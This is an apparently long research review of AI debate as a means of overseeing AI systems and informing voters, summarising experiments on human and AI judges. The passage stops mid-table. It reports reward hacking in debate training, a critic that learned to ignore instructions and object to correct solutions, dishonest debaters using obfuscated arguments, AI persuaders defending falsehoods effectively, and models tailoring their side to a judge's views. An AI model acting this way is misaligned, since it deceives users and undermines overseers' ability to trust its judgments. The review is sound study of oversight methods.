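Irving and colleagues tried a similar game with people. Two players saw a photo of a cat or a dog, and each could reveal one pixel to a judge who couldn't see the photo. In their example, the honest player says a certain spot is the cat's green eye, and the liar says it is a blade of grass. The honest player points out that grass would also be green just above or below the spot. The liar has to keep inventing details until one depends on the color of a single pixel, which the honest player then reveals. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie in this game, but they only played it informally.

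They also ran an automated test in which two AI players saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing pixels to an image classifier acting as judge. With six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits. When an honest player and a liar chose the pixels, the honest player won on 88.9% of the images, even though the liar could pick whichever false digit worked best, as long as it named that digit in advance. When the liar could switch to a different false digit during the game, the honest player won only 74.4% of the time.

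There is also a mathematical argument for debate. Suppose one AI claims that there are 80,000 prime numbers below a million, when there are 78,498. The opponent asks how many are in each half of the range. Because the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and the opponent picks that half and asks again. After about twenty rounds they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can test herself. Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect debaters, a judge limited to quick checks could settle any question in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in Go with a limit on turns. By checking proposed answers without a debate, the same judge could settle only questions in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify.

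All of this requires an opponent. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people talked to one AI at a time, and those who weren't confident of the answer found false claims as persuasive as true ones. When a listener is unsure, an arguer who is right may have no advantage unless an opponent refutes the false claims.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

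The mathematical proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. A real opponent may know that the count of primes is wrong without knowing which half contains the error. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano found this problem in debates between people. For every physics question they were studying, it seemed possible to defend a wrong answer with an argument that contained a fatal mistake but was very hard to fault at any particular step. In these obfuscated arguments, as they called them, both debaters know the conclusion is wrong but neither can find the flaw.

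Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses a 617-digit number that is known not to be prime but is extremely hard to factor. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that the big number has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without finding a factor. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is hard. They are more worried about long arguments on ordinary subjects.

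Suppose an AI forecasts that the rent cap will shrink the city's housing stock by 12%, and supports this with a hundred steps of calculation, one of which is wrong. The opposing AI has good reason to doubt the forecast, because similar ones have failed elsewhere, but it can't find the mistake. If it checks ten steps at random, it will miss the error 90% of the time. The judge then hears one side say that every step checked so far was correct, and the other say that there must be a mistake somewhere. She would hear much the same if the forecast were sound and the opponent were bluffing.

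*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) responds by changing who has to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each of these is to be true. The prover then picks a probability it considers too high or too low, and the debate continues with that smaller claim. If neither can find an error, the estimator wins. In the housing example, the estimator could assign low probabilities to many of the steps. The prover doesn't know where the mistake is either, so it can't reliably show that any of these probabilities is unreasonable.

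An honest estimator can provably beat a dishonest prover, on average, with computing effort comparable to the prover's. A July 2026 revision corrects an error in an earlier version of the main theorem. This protection against dishonest provers also makes the protocol reject some true claims. If a conclusion needs a hundred independent steps to be right and the estimator is 99% sure of each, the chance that all are right is only 37%. An honest prover therefore needs an argument that still holds despite small doubts about its parts, and for some true claims it won't find one.

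Brown-Cohen and colleagues say a protocol that rejects some sound but delicate arguments errs on the side of safety. That makes sense when the claim is that some AI-written code works, but it is less obviously safe in politics. If the protocol rejects a sound but delicate warning about a rent cap, the cap's supporters benefit.

### Experiments with a hidden text

The first clearly positive results came from experiments where the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had 19 people, most of them experienced debaters, debate and judge questions about science fiction stories. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. The debaters could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine, and the judge could ask questions and decide when to end the debate.

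The comparison condition was consultancy, in which one arguer defended an assigned answer, wrong half the time, and the judge could ask questions. Judges chose correctly in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, although the debates were about a third shorter and revealed only 3.5% of the story on average. Consultants assigned the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used stories from the same collection but had AI models do the arguing. Debates lasted three rounds, with a limit of 900 words in total. The 21 human judges had completed training and passed a selection test.

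| Experiment | Arguers | Judges | Debate | Consultancy | No help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% | Not measured (chance is 50%) |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% | Not measured (chance is 50%) |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | AI models | 76% | 54% | 48% |

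Debate gave no advantage with GPT-4 in the earlier study, apparently because GPT-4 was unconvincing when it argued for wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended a wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it defended a correct one. In Khan's study, published three months later, stronger models and better methods of choosing their arguments gave debate a ten-point advantage. All of these models are long out of date.

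The judges' mistakes suggest why an opponent helps. In about half of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the consultant was defending the false answer and the judge never extracted the decisive evidence. In a debate, the opponent can quote that evidence. But in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater did not make good use of important evidence in the story. These shares are based on only about two dozen mistakes in each condition.

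In Khan's experiment, judges who could question the debaters were no more accurate than judges who only read the transcript. Asking a chatbot follow-up questions may therefore help a voter less than one would expect if an opponent is already challenging what the chatbot says.

### When the arguers became more persuasive

Khan and colleagues also tested the effect of more persuasive arguers. A model wrote several drafts of each argument, 16 in the main version, and another model picked the one most likely to convince a judge. The model that chose had not read the story and didn't know which answer was right. As the arguers became more persuasive, AI judges became more accurate when they heard two debaters but less accurate when they heard one consultant.

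The judge's accuracy falls with a stronger consultant partly because of how accuracy is calculated. It is the average of how often she believes a consultant that is right and how often she disbelieves one that is wrong. If a weak consultant convinces her 80% of the time when it is right and 40% when it is wrong, her accuracy is the average of 80% and 60%, or 70%. If a stronger one convinces her 95% and 75% of the time, her accuracy falls to 60%. A consultant that always convinced her would leave her at 50%, the same as guessing. In the experiment, the models already argued well for correct answers, so choosing among drafts mostly improved their arguments for wrong ones.

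With two debaters, accuracy depends on how much better the honest one does. Khan and colleagues rated debaters with the Elo system used in chess, which predicts how often one player will beat another from the difference in their ratings:

accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the honest debater's rating minus the liar's. A lead of 100 points means the judge is right 64% of the time, and a lead of 200 means 76%. In the experiment, d grew as debaters became more persuasive, because the more persuasive debaters had a bigger advantage when defending the correct answer. If greater persuasiveness had raised both ratings equally, d and the judge's accuracy would have stayed the same.

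This is the best evidence that evenly matched arguers can protect a listener who knows less. Greater skill helped the side arguing for the truth more than it helped the other side. But the evidence is narrow. The questions were about short stories, each had two possible answers, and the researchers had selected questions on which all careful readers agreed. Software verified the debaters' quotes. The researchers made the debaters more persuasive by choosing among drafts, not by training a model to win, and the judges whose accuracy rose were AI models. Human judges in the main test saw only highly persuasive debaters, so their results can't show whether accuracy rises with persuasiveness.

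For human judges, the closest thing to a trend is the earlier study's comparison of GPT-4 with skilled people. Judges were more accurate with people than with GPT-4 in debates (84% versus 78%) and less accurate in consultancies (74% versus 80%). This is the same pattern, but neither difference was statistically significant, and people differ from GPT-4 in many ways besides persuasiveness.

Stronger debaters used more genuine quotes, so they were more persuasive partly because they gave the judge better evidence. But in Hackenburg's experiments, where an AI argued about politics without an opponent, the most persuasive versions were less accurate.

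Khan and colleagues tested how much the quotes mattered by having debaters use only quotes, only arguments, or both. AI judges were most accurate with quotes alone and least accurate with arguments alone, so adding arguments to the quotes helped the debater who was defending the wrong answer. This is some evidence for giving people facts instead of arguments, provided that opponents choose the facts. They still used both in their main experiment because that is closer to how people use AI.

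### Judges who can see the same evidence

When the judge can't read the story being debated, debate looks useful partly because the judge has no other way to learn what happened. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on nine sets of questions, most of which hid nothing from the judge. The sets covered mathematics, logic, science and images as well as hidden texts, and the study used 128 questions from each set. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and the judges were mostly weaker models.

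Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy throughout, but consultancy is a weak comparison because the consultant defended a wrong answer half the time. The researchers also had the judges answer alone. When the debaters could read a text that was hidden from the judge, every judge except the weakest did better with debate than alone. On the text questions with nothing hidden, GPT-3.5 did slightly better after a debate, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference, and the weakest model did worse. Gemini 1.5 Pro also did worse after judging debates between copies of itself. On the hidden-text questions, judges did best when they could read the text themselves. More persuasive debaters raised accuracy only modestly, and the trend was less clear when nothing was hidden, so Khan's result may not extend far beyond stories.

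In another test, the AI chose which answer to defend, which is closer to how people use chatbots. It chose correctly on 88% of the hidden-text questions. When it argued alone, judges tended to accept its answer whether it was right or wrong. Adding an opponent made judges much better at noticing wrong answers, but also more likely to reject correct ones.

Giving an AI an opponent can make the judge less accurate if the AI is usually right. If the AI answers 88 of 100 questions correctly and the judge believes it 90% of the time whether it is right or wrong, she gets about 80 right. If an opponent makes her believe it 80% of the time when it is right and 40% when it is wrong, she gets about 78 right. The figures for how often she believes it are invented, but on hidden-text questions judges were less accurate overall when the AI had an opponent.

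Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, partly avoided this problem by letting the second AI agree with the first. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or logic puzzle, a critic supported or disputed it, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. They compared this with a proposer that defended its own solution without a critic. In three of five pairs of models, the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point measure that gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions. Judges in these pairs accepted fewer wrong solutions with the critic than without it, and rejected about as many correct ones. In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference.

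Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what it said. In the three successful pairs, the judge worked through the problem itself in at least 91% of the correct post-debate verdicts the researchers reviewed. In the other two, the figure was between 16% and 53%, and the judges often just summarized what the critic had said. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but a voter who reads two AI systems disagreeing about rent control and checks neither resembles the judges who gained nothing.

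One critique accounted for nearly all the improvement, and further rounds of rebuttal didn't help. Paired advocates can't work in quite the same way, because an assigned opponent has to object even when the first answer is right.

### Training AI systems to debate

These experiments used existing models, but the original proposal was to train AI systems by having them debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported an early success with this kind of training, using stories the judge could not see.

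Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether debate training could prevent reward hacking, in which an AI learns to get high marks from its judge without doing the task better. They trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family on hard mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as judge. When the judge saw only the solutions, its marks kept rising while the share of correct solutions peaked at 72.6% and then fell. When the same model also learned to criticize the solutions, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the true answers instead of the judge's verdicts reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

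The stability matters more than the small gain of two points, because without known answers a developer can't tell when accuracy has started to fall and training should stop. Trained arguers can still learn to exploit a judge's errors, and the researchers had to limit the length of critiques to keep the game balanced.

The training also overrode instructions. In one version, the researchers told the critic to confirm correct solutions and object only to real flaws. But the critic got a higher reward when the judge rejected a solution, so it learned to object anyway, and by late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct. Training overrode harmful instructions too. A model told to give wrong answers learned to give correct ones because they were easier to defend. If a company told its political debaters to be fair but trained them to win over readers, the training would probably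 override the instruction.

### The conditions behind the good results

The good results come from questions that had a correct answer and evidence that the debaters or the judge could check, by verifying a quote from the story or working through a calculation. The opponent was also able to find the flaw in a wrong argument and had a reason to look for it. The question of whether the rent cap covers a building meets all of these conditions. How much housing the city will have in ten years also has a correct answer, but nobody can look it up yet, and the opponent may be unable to find the mistake in a long calculation. Whether it is fair to limit what a landlord may charge has no answer that a judge could check.

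Khan and colleagues point out that without verified quotes, a lying debater could invent an entirely different story and the judge couldn't tell. Political debaters can quote documents, such as the text of a measure, but genuine quotes can still be selected to favor one side. The voter then relies on the opposing debater to know what was left out.

Using the same model on both sides makes the debaters equally skilled, whereas in a courtroom one side may have better lawyers and more money. It also gives them the same gaps in knowledge. If one copy has seen almost nothing about a city's rent cap, the other probably hasn't either, and neither will notice what is missing.

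Two evenly matched debaters can also both be more capable than the judge. In Michael's debates between people, the two best judges were right in all 36 debates they judged. But in 38% of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest side, and in a quarter the judge had stopped after a single round. These judges were trying to earn high scores and knew that exactly one answer was correct. They also learned after every debate whether they had chosen it, while a voter reading arguments from two AI systems may never find out that she believed the wrong one.

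## Debate before people who already hold a view

The judges in the story experiments had no reason to prefer either answer before they heard the arguments, but voters often do. A landlord who expects rent control to ruin her may read a debate about it looking for confirmation, so an honest debater has to overcome her existing belief as well as the opponent. Two experiments tested debate on people who already leaned one way on a question of fact, and compared it with consultancy, in which a single AI defends an assigned answer whether or not it is correct.

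### Claims about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, surveyed 650 Americans, drawn from both supporters and opponents of COVID-19 vaccines, and kept 68 who gave clear and consistent answers. Half held mainstream scientific views of the pandemic, and the other half were skeptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks don't work.

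The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles, such as the claim that men often have higher antibody levels than women after exposure. A judge said whether a claim was true before and after reading three rounds of argument by GPT-4o, and could ask questions during the argument. In debates, one copy of GPT-4o argued that the claim was true and another that it was false. The AIs could cite both reliable sources and misinformation, but the judges couldn't read those sources.

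Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups, from 64.2% to 71.1% among mainstream judges and from 62.0% to 69.0% among skeptics. Consultancy lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 55.9% among mainstream judges but raised it from 59.3% to 64.3% among skeptics.

Rahman and colleagues report that mainstream judges' final scores were 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy, which uses a single adviser. Skeptics' final scores were 4.7 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the larger difference comes from how badly mainstream judges did with a single adviser. When the adviser argued against a correct answer, mainstream judges abandoned that answer 60% of the time, compared with 39% for skeptics.

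The comparison probably makes debate look better than it is, because the debates came after the consultancy sessions. Only 51 of the 68 judges took part in the debates. The researchers had picked people who engaged thoughtfully with the consultancy sessions, which had also given them practice.

A single adviser can be more useful than a debate if the adviser is usually right, as Kenton and colleagues found with hidden texts. In the COVID-19 consultancy sessions, judges gave the correct answer 84% of the time when the adviser was right and 37% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 70% after debates. On these figures, people would be more accurate with an adviser than with a debate if the adviser were right more than about 70% of the time. Chatbots are probably right more often than that about well-established facts, but perhaps not about the details of a city's rent cap.

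Skeptics and mainstream judges were almost equally accurate at the start, so skepticism about vaccines had little to do with getting these claims wrong. The experiment is good evidence that debate can help people on both sides assess individual claims. It is much weaker evidence that debate could change a skeptic's general view of vaccines, because the researchers didn't ask about that view again.

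### Ten scientific topics

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used questions on which a mistaken general belief led people to the wrong answer. Their experiments had 507 participants and covered ten scientific and technological topics, including nuclear fusion, quantum computers and supersonic aircraft.

People asked about supersonic aircraft first said whether they thought humans had built any. They then chose between two more specific statements: that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it only funded exploratory research and gave up. Someone who thinks such aircraft never existed will tend to pick the false statement about research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated these statements over three rounds, in turns of at most 100 words, and people chose again. In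 one debate, the honest side pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976, and its opponent replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. A voter could settle this with a quick search, but the researchers had told participants not to look anything up.

In the main debate experiment, the accuracy of the 92 participants rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among 80 people who questioned a single adviser instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, but average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

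Guessing between two statements gives the right answer half the time, so 57.6% is a modest result. Of the 92 judges, 39 chose the false statement after an AI had argued against it. Most people who started out wrong kept their answer. The debate corrected 19 of these 54 people and misled 4 of the 38 who had started out right. In the COVID-19 experiment, it corrected roughly four in ten of the mainstream judges' mistakes.

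With only 92 people, the true accuracy after debate could be anywhere from about 47% to 67%, a range that includes the accuracy expected from guessing. People in two other experiments by Carro and colleagues also read a debate on their own before discussing it. Including them brings the total to 324 people, of whom 48% were right before the debate and 59% afterward. This gain of about ten points is smaller than the headline result of sixteen, but the larger sample makes it a more reliable estimate.

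| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, mainstream views | 64% | 71% | 63% | 56% |
| COVID-19, skeptical views | 62% | 69% | 59% | 64% |
| Ten topics, correct general belief | 62% | 70% | 60% | 58% |
| Ten topics, mistaken general belief | 20% | 44% | 38% | 34% |

In the main experiment on the ten topics, debate most helped people who held a mistaken general belief, but they were still right less than half the time. They had the most room to improve, and their gain, taken by itself, is not statistically significant after adjusting for the number of tests.

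Carro and colleagues also tested whether correcting one belief would help people with related questions. They had 89 people read a debate on one question and then answer a different one on the same topic. On the new question, 58.4% were right, compared with 50.6% on the question they had answered before the debate. The researchers write in their introduction that the benefit transfers, but the p-value is 1.0 after adjustment for the number of tests. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if people were only guessing. These data neither establish a transfer nor rule one out, since the plausible range for accuracy on the new question runs from 49% to 67%. A voter who learns from a debate that the rent cap doesn't cover her building may keep all her other beliefs about the cap.

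Even these results may be too encouraging for politics. The researchers chose topics that most people know little about, so the participants' beliefs were often hardly more than guesses. A tenant's or landlord's beliefs about rent control are probably harder to change. The researchers also wrote the true and false statements themselves, and no outside experts checked them.

### When the truth is more persuasive

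Debate depends on true positions being easier to defend than false ones. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (November 2026), true positions were easier for an AI arguing alone to defend only when its listeners were already confident of their answer.

The participants answered puzzles, such as whether the water in a pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the pool. An AI then discussed some of their answers with them. The researchers pooled 677 conversations in which the AI argued against the participant's answer. Among people whose confidence was 50 out of 100, the AI's persuasion rate was only about one percentage point higher when it argued for a true position than when it argued for a false one. At a confidence of 90, the difference was about 17 points.

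Nearly all of this advantage came from people who were confidently right and kept their answer. Confidence made much less difference to people who were wrong. The advantage therefore protects correct beliefs more than it corrects mistaken ones. Even so, the researchers' model predicts that an AI arguing for a falsehood would still persuade about 60% of people who were right and 90% confident. High confidence did not guarantee a right answer either, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

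The advantage of true answers also appeared only in conversation. When the AI stated an answer without giving reasons, true answers were no more persuasive than false ones. Conversation may help because a confident person can compare each argument with what she knows and ask about anything that doesn't fit.

In one of the experiments, other participants did some of the persuading. They succeeded 65% of the time when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood. The AI succeeded 78% of the time when arguing for the truth and 63% when arguing for a falsehood. The smaller gap between the AI's two rates could be due to chance, but the AI was clearly much better than people at defending false answers.

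An opposing advocate may help most when people are unsure of their view. Among Rahman's judges who had low confidence in their first answer, 76.7% were right after a debate and only 56.4% after consultancy. Among the most confident, the figures were 70.7% and 63.4%. Debate corrected 62% of the wrong answers given with low confidence, but only a third of those given with high confidence. Debate would probably do more for a voter who is unsure whether the rent cap covers her building than for one who is certain that it does.

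### AI systems as judges

A voter who doesn't want to read a whole debate could ask another chatbot which side was right. Developers who train models through debate also use AI judges, as Kenton's team did. But the AI judges in Carro's experiments benefited from debate less reliably than people did.

Of eight models given no particular belief to hold, only GPT-5.2 was clearly more accurate after a debate, improving from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance, and Gemma, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. The larger models already knew most of the answers, so they had little to learn from a debate. To make the models more like mistaken people, the researchers told them to hold a false general belief. Debate then corrected some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistakes but made GPT-5.2 less accurate. These results are hard to interpret because the models may just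 have been playing the role they were given.

The small models were also very sensitive to the order of the arguments. Llama was right 83% of the time when the true side came first and 42% when it came second. Claude showed no such effect.

Rahman and colleagues found that GPT-4o did about as well as people at judging the COVID-19 debates. It did better, at 78.5%, when the researchers gave it the background and beliefs of one of the human judges and let the debaters see this profile. They tested climate change claims only with AI judges, so those results can't show whether debate corrects people's beliefs. About four in five of the climate claims were true, so a judge that answered "true" every time would have scored well.

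### Voting and discussion

Carro and colleagues tested whether several judges do better than one by combining the answers of people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. The researchers formed the groups afterward, so the members never voted together. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When more confident members' votes counted for more, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. After the debate, weighting the votes made the result correct in only two more groups.

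Simple arithmetic explains most of the benefit of voting. If three people each have a probability p of being right, and their mistakes are independent, the probability that the majority is right is:

3p² − 2p³

About 59% of the people in these experiments were right after the debate, and for p = 0.59 the formula gives 63%, almost exactly what the groups achieved. But voting lowers accuracy when most people are wrong. For p = 0.40, the majority is right only 35% of the time. In the experiment, groups voted correctly after the debate 83% of the time when most members began with a correct general belief, but only 42% of the time when most began with a mistaken one.

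After reading a debate, 127 people discussed it in small groups for up to ten minutes. Their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Seven people switched from the right answer to the wrong one, and six switched the other way.

Carro and colleagues also found, in a study of AI judges rather than people, that a judge in the minority was more likely to give way when it was right than when it was wrong. The researchers set up panels of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, told some to hold a true general belief and others a false one, and had them discuss a debate. They compared these panels with diverse ones, for which they used five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and gave each judge a different demographic background.

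| Panel of AI judges | Minority judges who were right and gave way | Minority judges who were wrong and switched to the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three diverse judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven diverse judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

AI judges clearly tended to follow the majority. In panels of three copies, those in the minority changed their answer about three times as often as those in the majority. Correct judges seemed to give way more easily, but that difference was not statistically significant. The reversal in diverse panels was significant only with seven judges. In those panels, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% during the discussion, while in panels of seven copies it fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. The diverse judges differed in both model and demographic background, so it is unclear which of these helped.

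A diverse panel of judges could help because different judges make different mistakes. In a debate about whether the rent cap covers a building, a housing lawyer might notice that one side has misread the measure, and a tenant might know that the owner never rebuilt the building. Copies of one model tend to miss the same things, and increasing the panel from three copies to seven did not reliably improve its accuracy.

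Adding human judges helps only if the debate first brings most of them to the right answer. Suppose 101 people vote on a factual question and make independent mistakes. If each has a 59% chance of being right, like Carro's judges overall, the majority will be right about 97% of the time. That falls to about 11% if each has a 44% chance, like the people who began with a mistaken general belief. The mistakes also won't be independent if everyone reads the same debate between two copies of the same model, since a misleading argument that fools one voter may fool many others.

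## Rival arguments on political questions without an agreed answer

Researchers can measure the success of a debate about whether supersonic airliners ever flew by counting how many people reach the right answer. They can't do this for a debate about whether a city should limit rents, which has no right answer because two voters can accept the same studies and still disagree about what is fair. One possible measure for such a debate is whether each voter, after hearing everything relevant, ends up with the opinion that best fits her own values.

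### Strong and weak arguments

Research on framing suggests that rival arguments can do this. In *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing* (2004), the political scientists Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault asked people whether they would let an extremist group hold a rally. 85% said yes when the question began with the importance of free speech, compared with 45% when it began with the risk of violence.

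In most framing experiments at the time, each person heard only one side. Sniderman and Theriault also gave some people both sides, and those people's answers followed their general principles more closely. People who put freedom ahead of order tended to support allowing the rally, and people with the opposite priorities tended to oppose it. A second experiment had a similar result for government spending to help the poor, where the two considerations were the chance to get ahead and the cost in taxes.

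This may be the best that paired advocates can do on a question of values. After hearing both sides, a voter who cares most about secure housing would support the rent cap, and one who cares most about property rights would oppose it. Neither would simply have followed whichever argument she happened to hear. But the result doesn't show that people reconsidered their principles, or that they should have kept them.

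The result also depended on the arguments. People find both free speech and public safety compelling. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested what happens when one side has a weaker argument. They first had people rate arguments about a proposal to limit development around a city. Preserving open space was a strong argument for the limit, and its economic cost was a strong argument against it. A weaker argument for the limit was that it would build stronger communities, and a weaker one against it was that voters lacked the expertise to decide. Other participants then read various combinations of these arguments, some with the same argument repeated.

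Two strong arguments on opposite sides roughly canceled each other out. When one side's argument was strong and the other's was weak, opinion moved toward the strong side, and repeating the weak argument did little to change that. A weak argument sometimes pushed people away from the side it supported.

A strong frame comes to mind easily and seems relevant, but it may still be unsound. Chong and Druckman warn in another article that strong frames can rest on exaggeration or lies. "Rent control destroys cities" may persuade more people than a careful, better-supported point about maintenance budgets. Giving both sides equal time doesn't correct for this. In the debates about short stories, researchers could check whether the more persuasive side was right, but on a question of values they have nothing to check it against.

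An AI summary of the debate may also drop the weaker arguments before a voter sees them. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) adapted Chong and Druckman's method to a proposal to allow apartment buildings in single-family zones and to a university's decision about hosting a controversial speaker. They wrote a text with four arguments on each issue and passed it through a chain of 100 AI agents, each of which told the next what was important.

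At the end, the texts contained 25% of the key points in the strong arguments and 14% of those in the weak ones. The texts preserved arguments for and against a proposal about equally well, so there was little sign of a political lean. Competition seems to have hurt the weak arguments most. The environmental case for apartments kept 34% of its key points when it appeared alone, but only 14% when it appeared with the other three arguments.

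Few news stories pass through 100 AI systems, but the gap between strong and weak arguments had appeared by the twentieth step. The measure relied on particular terms, so it could count a paraphrase as a loss. In a separate test, a text that set out three perspectives on data privacy kept fewer than one on average. A balanced debate about rent control could therefore reach many voters as only the two or three points everyone already knew.

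### Competition between interested parties

In the framing experiments, researchers supplied the arguments. In an actual dispute, each side decides what to reveal, and people have long hoped that rivals will expose whatever the other side hides. The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts examined this hope in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986). Milgrom's earlier model of a salesman relied on a sceptical buyer who knew what the salesman wanted. He and Roberts asked whether a rival could protect someone who isn't sceptical at all.

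Suppose a voter is choosing the highest yearly rent increase the city will allow, and she would choose 4% if she saw all the evidence. Landlords want a higher limit and tenants want a lower one. Both groups have all the evidence, neither can lie about it, and she takes what she hears at face value. If she is leaning toward 6%, the tenants can bring her back to 4% by revealing what the landlords left out. If she is leaning toward 2%, the landlords can do the same. Neither group can keep her away from 4%, so she ends up there without having to suspect either group.

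Milgrom and Roberts found that competition isn't generally enough to protect an unsophisticated decision-maker. It protects her here because the claims are verifiable and because, whenever missing evidence misleads her, someone who has that evidence gains by revealing it, but either condition can fail in politics.

A voter can check a claim about last year's average rent but can't yet check a forecast for 2036, and nobody can verify that a rent cap is unfair. Voters may not check even the claims they can. In their 2026 experiments with AI and human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that people's feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

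The two sides may also both leave something out. Suppose there is good evidence that the city could lower rents by allowing taller buildings. Landlords don't want the competition, and their tenants don't want years of construction next door, so neither group mentions it. People who would like to move to the city have the most to gain, but nobody in the debate speaks for them. An AI could argue for them at almost no cost, which would be an advantage over human campaigns, but somebody would first have to notice that they were missing.

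Even when every condition holds, competition only brings out the evidence. Another voter with the same evidence might choose 8% because she cares more about landlords' incomes, and Milgrom and Roberts's argument gives no basis for deciding which voter is right.

### One model on both sides

An obvious way to make the advocates equal is to have the same AI model argue both sides. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) examines AI debates on questions without a correct answer. Most were moral dilemmas, such as whether to break the law to keep a promise, and some were contentious questions, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity.

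The researchers asked four models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) each question five times and treated each model's most common answer as its existing view. They dropped every question where rewording changed any model's answer, which left 145 of 300. The models then debated each other over three rounds, with about 200 words per turn. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the winner.

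All four models were more persuasive when they argued for the view they already held. If the same is true when a model debates itself, the two copies won't be equally matched, because one has to argue against the model's own view.

The judge may partly explain this result. In debates, Haiku tended to pick the same side of a question whoever argued for it, about 85% of the time. If it shared the debaters' views, as models trained on similar text may well do, it would favor arguments for those views regardless of their quality. It fits this explanation that when GPT-5 compared single arguments by the same model, it rated those against the model's own view as clearer and more relevant. The arguments that lost more debates were therefore apparently better written. No people judged these debates, and a voter who doesn't share the models' views might have reached different verdicts.

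As the judge, Haiku was less consistent after hearing a single adviser (78%) than after a debate. One adviser moved it away from its usual answer more often than two opposed advisers did, which resembles Sniderman and Theriault's finding.

Another problem with using different models for the two sides is that they may not be equally skilled. The strongest debater, o3, won more than 70% of its debates when both sides wrote at the same time. Two models of similar skill, each leaning toward the side it defends, would be better, but on many local issues a developer might not find such a pair.

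When debaters took turns, the judge also favored the second speaker in five of the six pairings of models. The second speaker can answer every argument and gets the last word. This bias is easy to fix by having both sides write each round at the same time.

Carro and colleagues also described a judge whose outlook conflicted with a model's own view, then let the model choose which side to defend. For example, they told a model that put duty above retribution that the judge was vindictive and inclined toward vigilante justice. The models often switched to the side such a judge would prefer, but rarely abandoned their own view when given no description of the judge. The judge who decided the debates had no assigned personality, so the experiment doesn't show whether switching would have helped the models win.

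Chatbots that remember a voter's politics could all give her similar answers. If two of them have a record that she rents, and each can choose its side, both may argue for a rent cap. Assigning them opposing sides prevents this, but the one opposing the cap might still soften its argument to please her. She would then hear a weaker case against the cap than a landlord would.

### When only one side argues through AI

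In a real campaign, one side might have an AI when the other doesn't. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. Three of their four experiments covered ten UK policy positions, and the AI models used the fact-heavy strategy that had worked best in earlier research. Participants weren't told whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

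The human persuaders had an incentive to do well, since the best in most groups won £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They also chose the topics themselves.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Change in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary survey workers | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
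| 19 professional canvassers | Saw the topics a week ahead | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 87 survey workers who did best in a tournament of 1,154 | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
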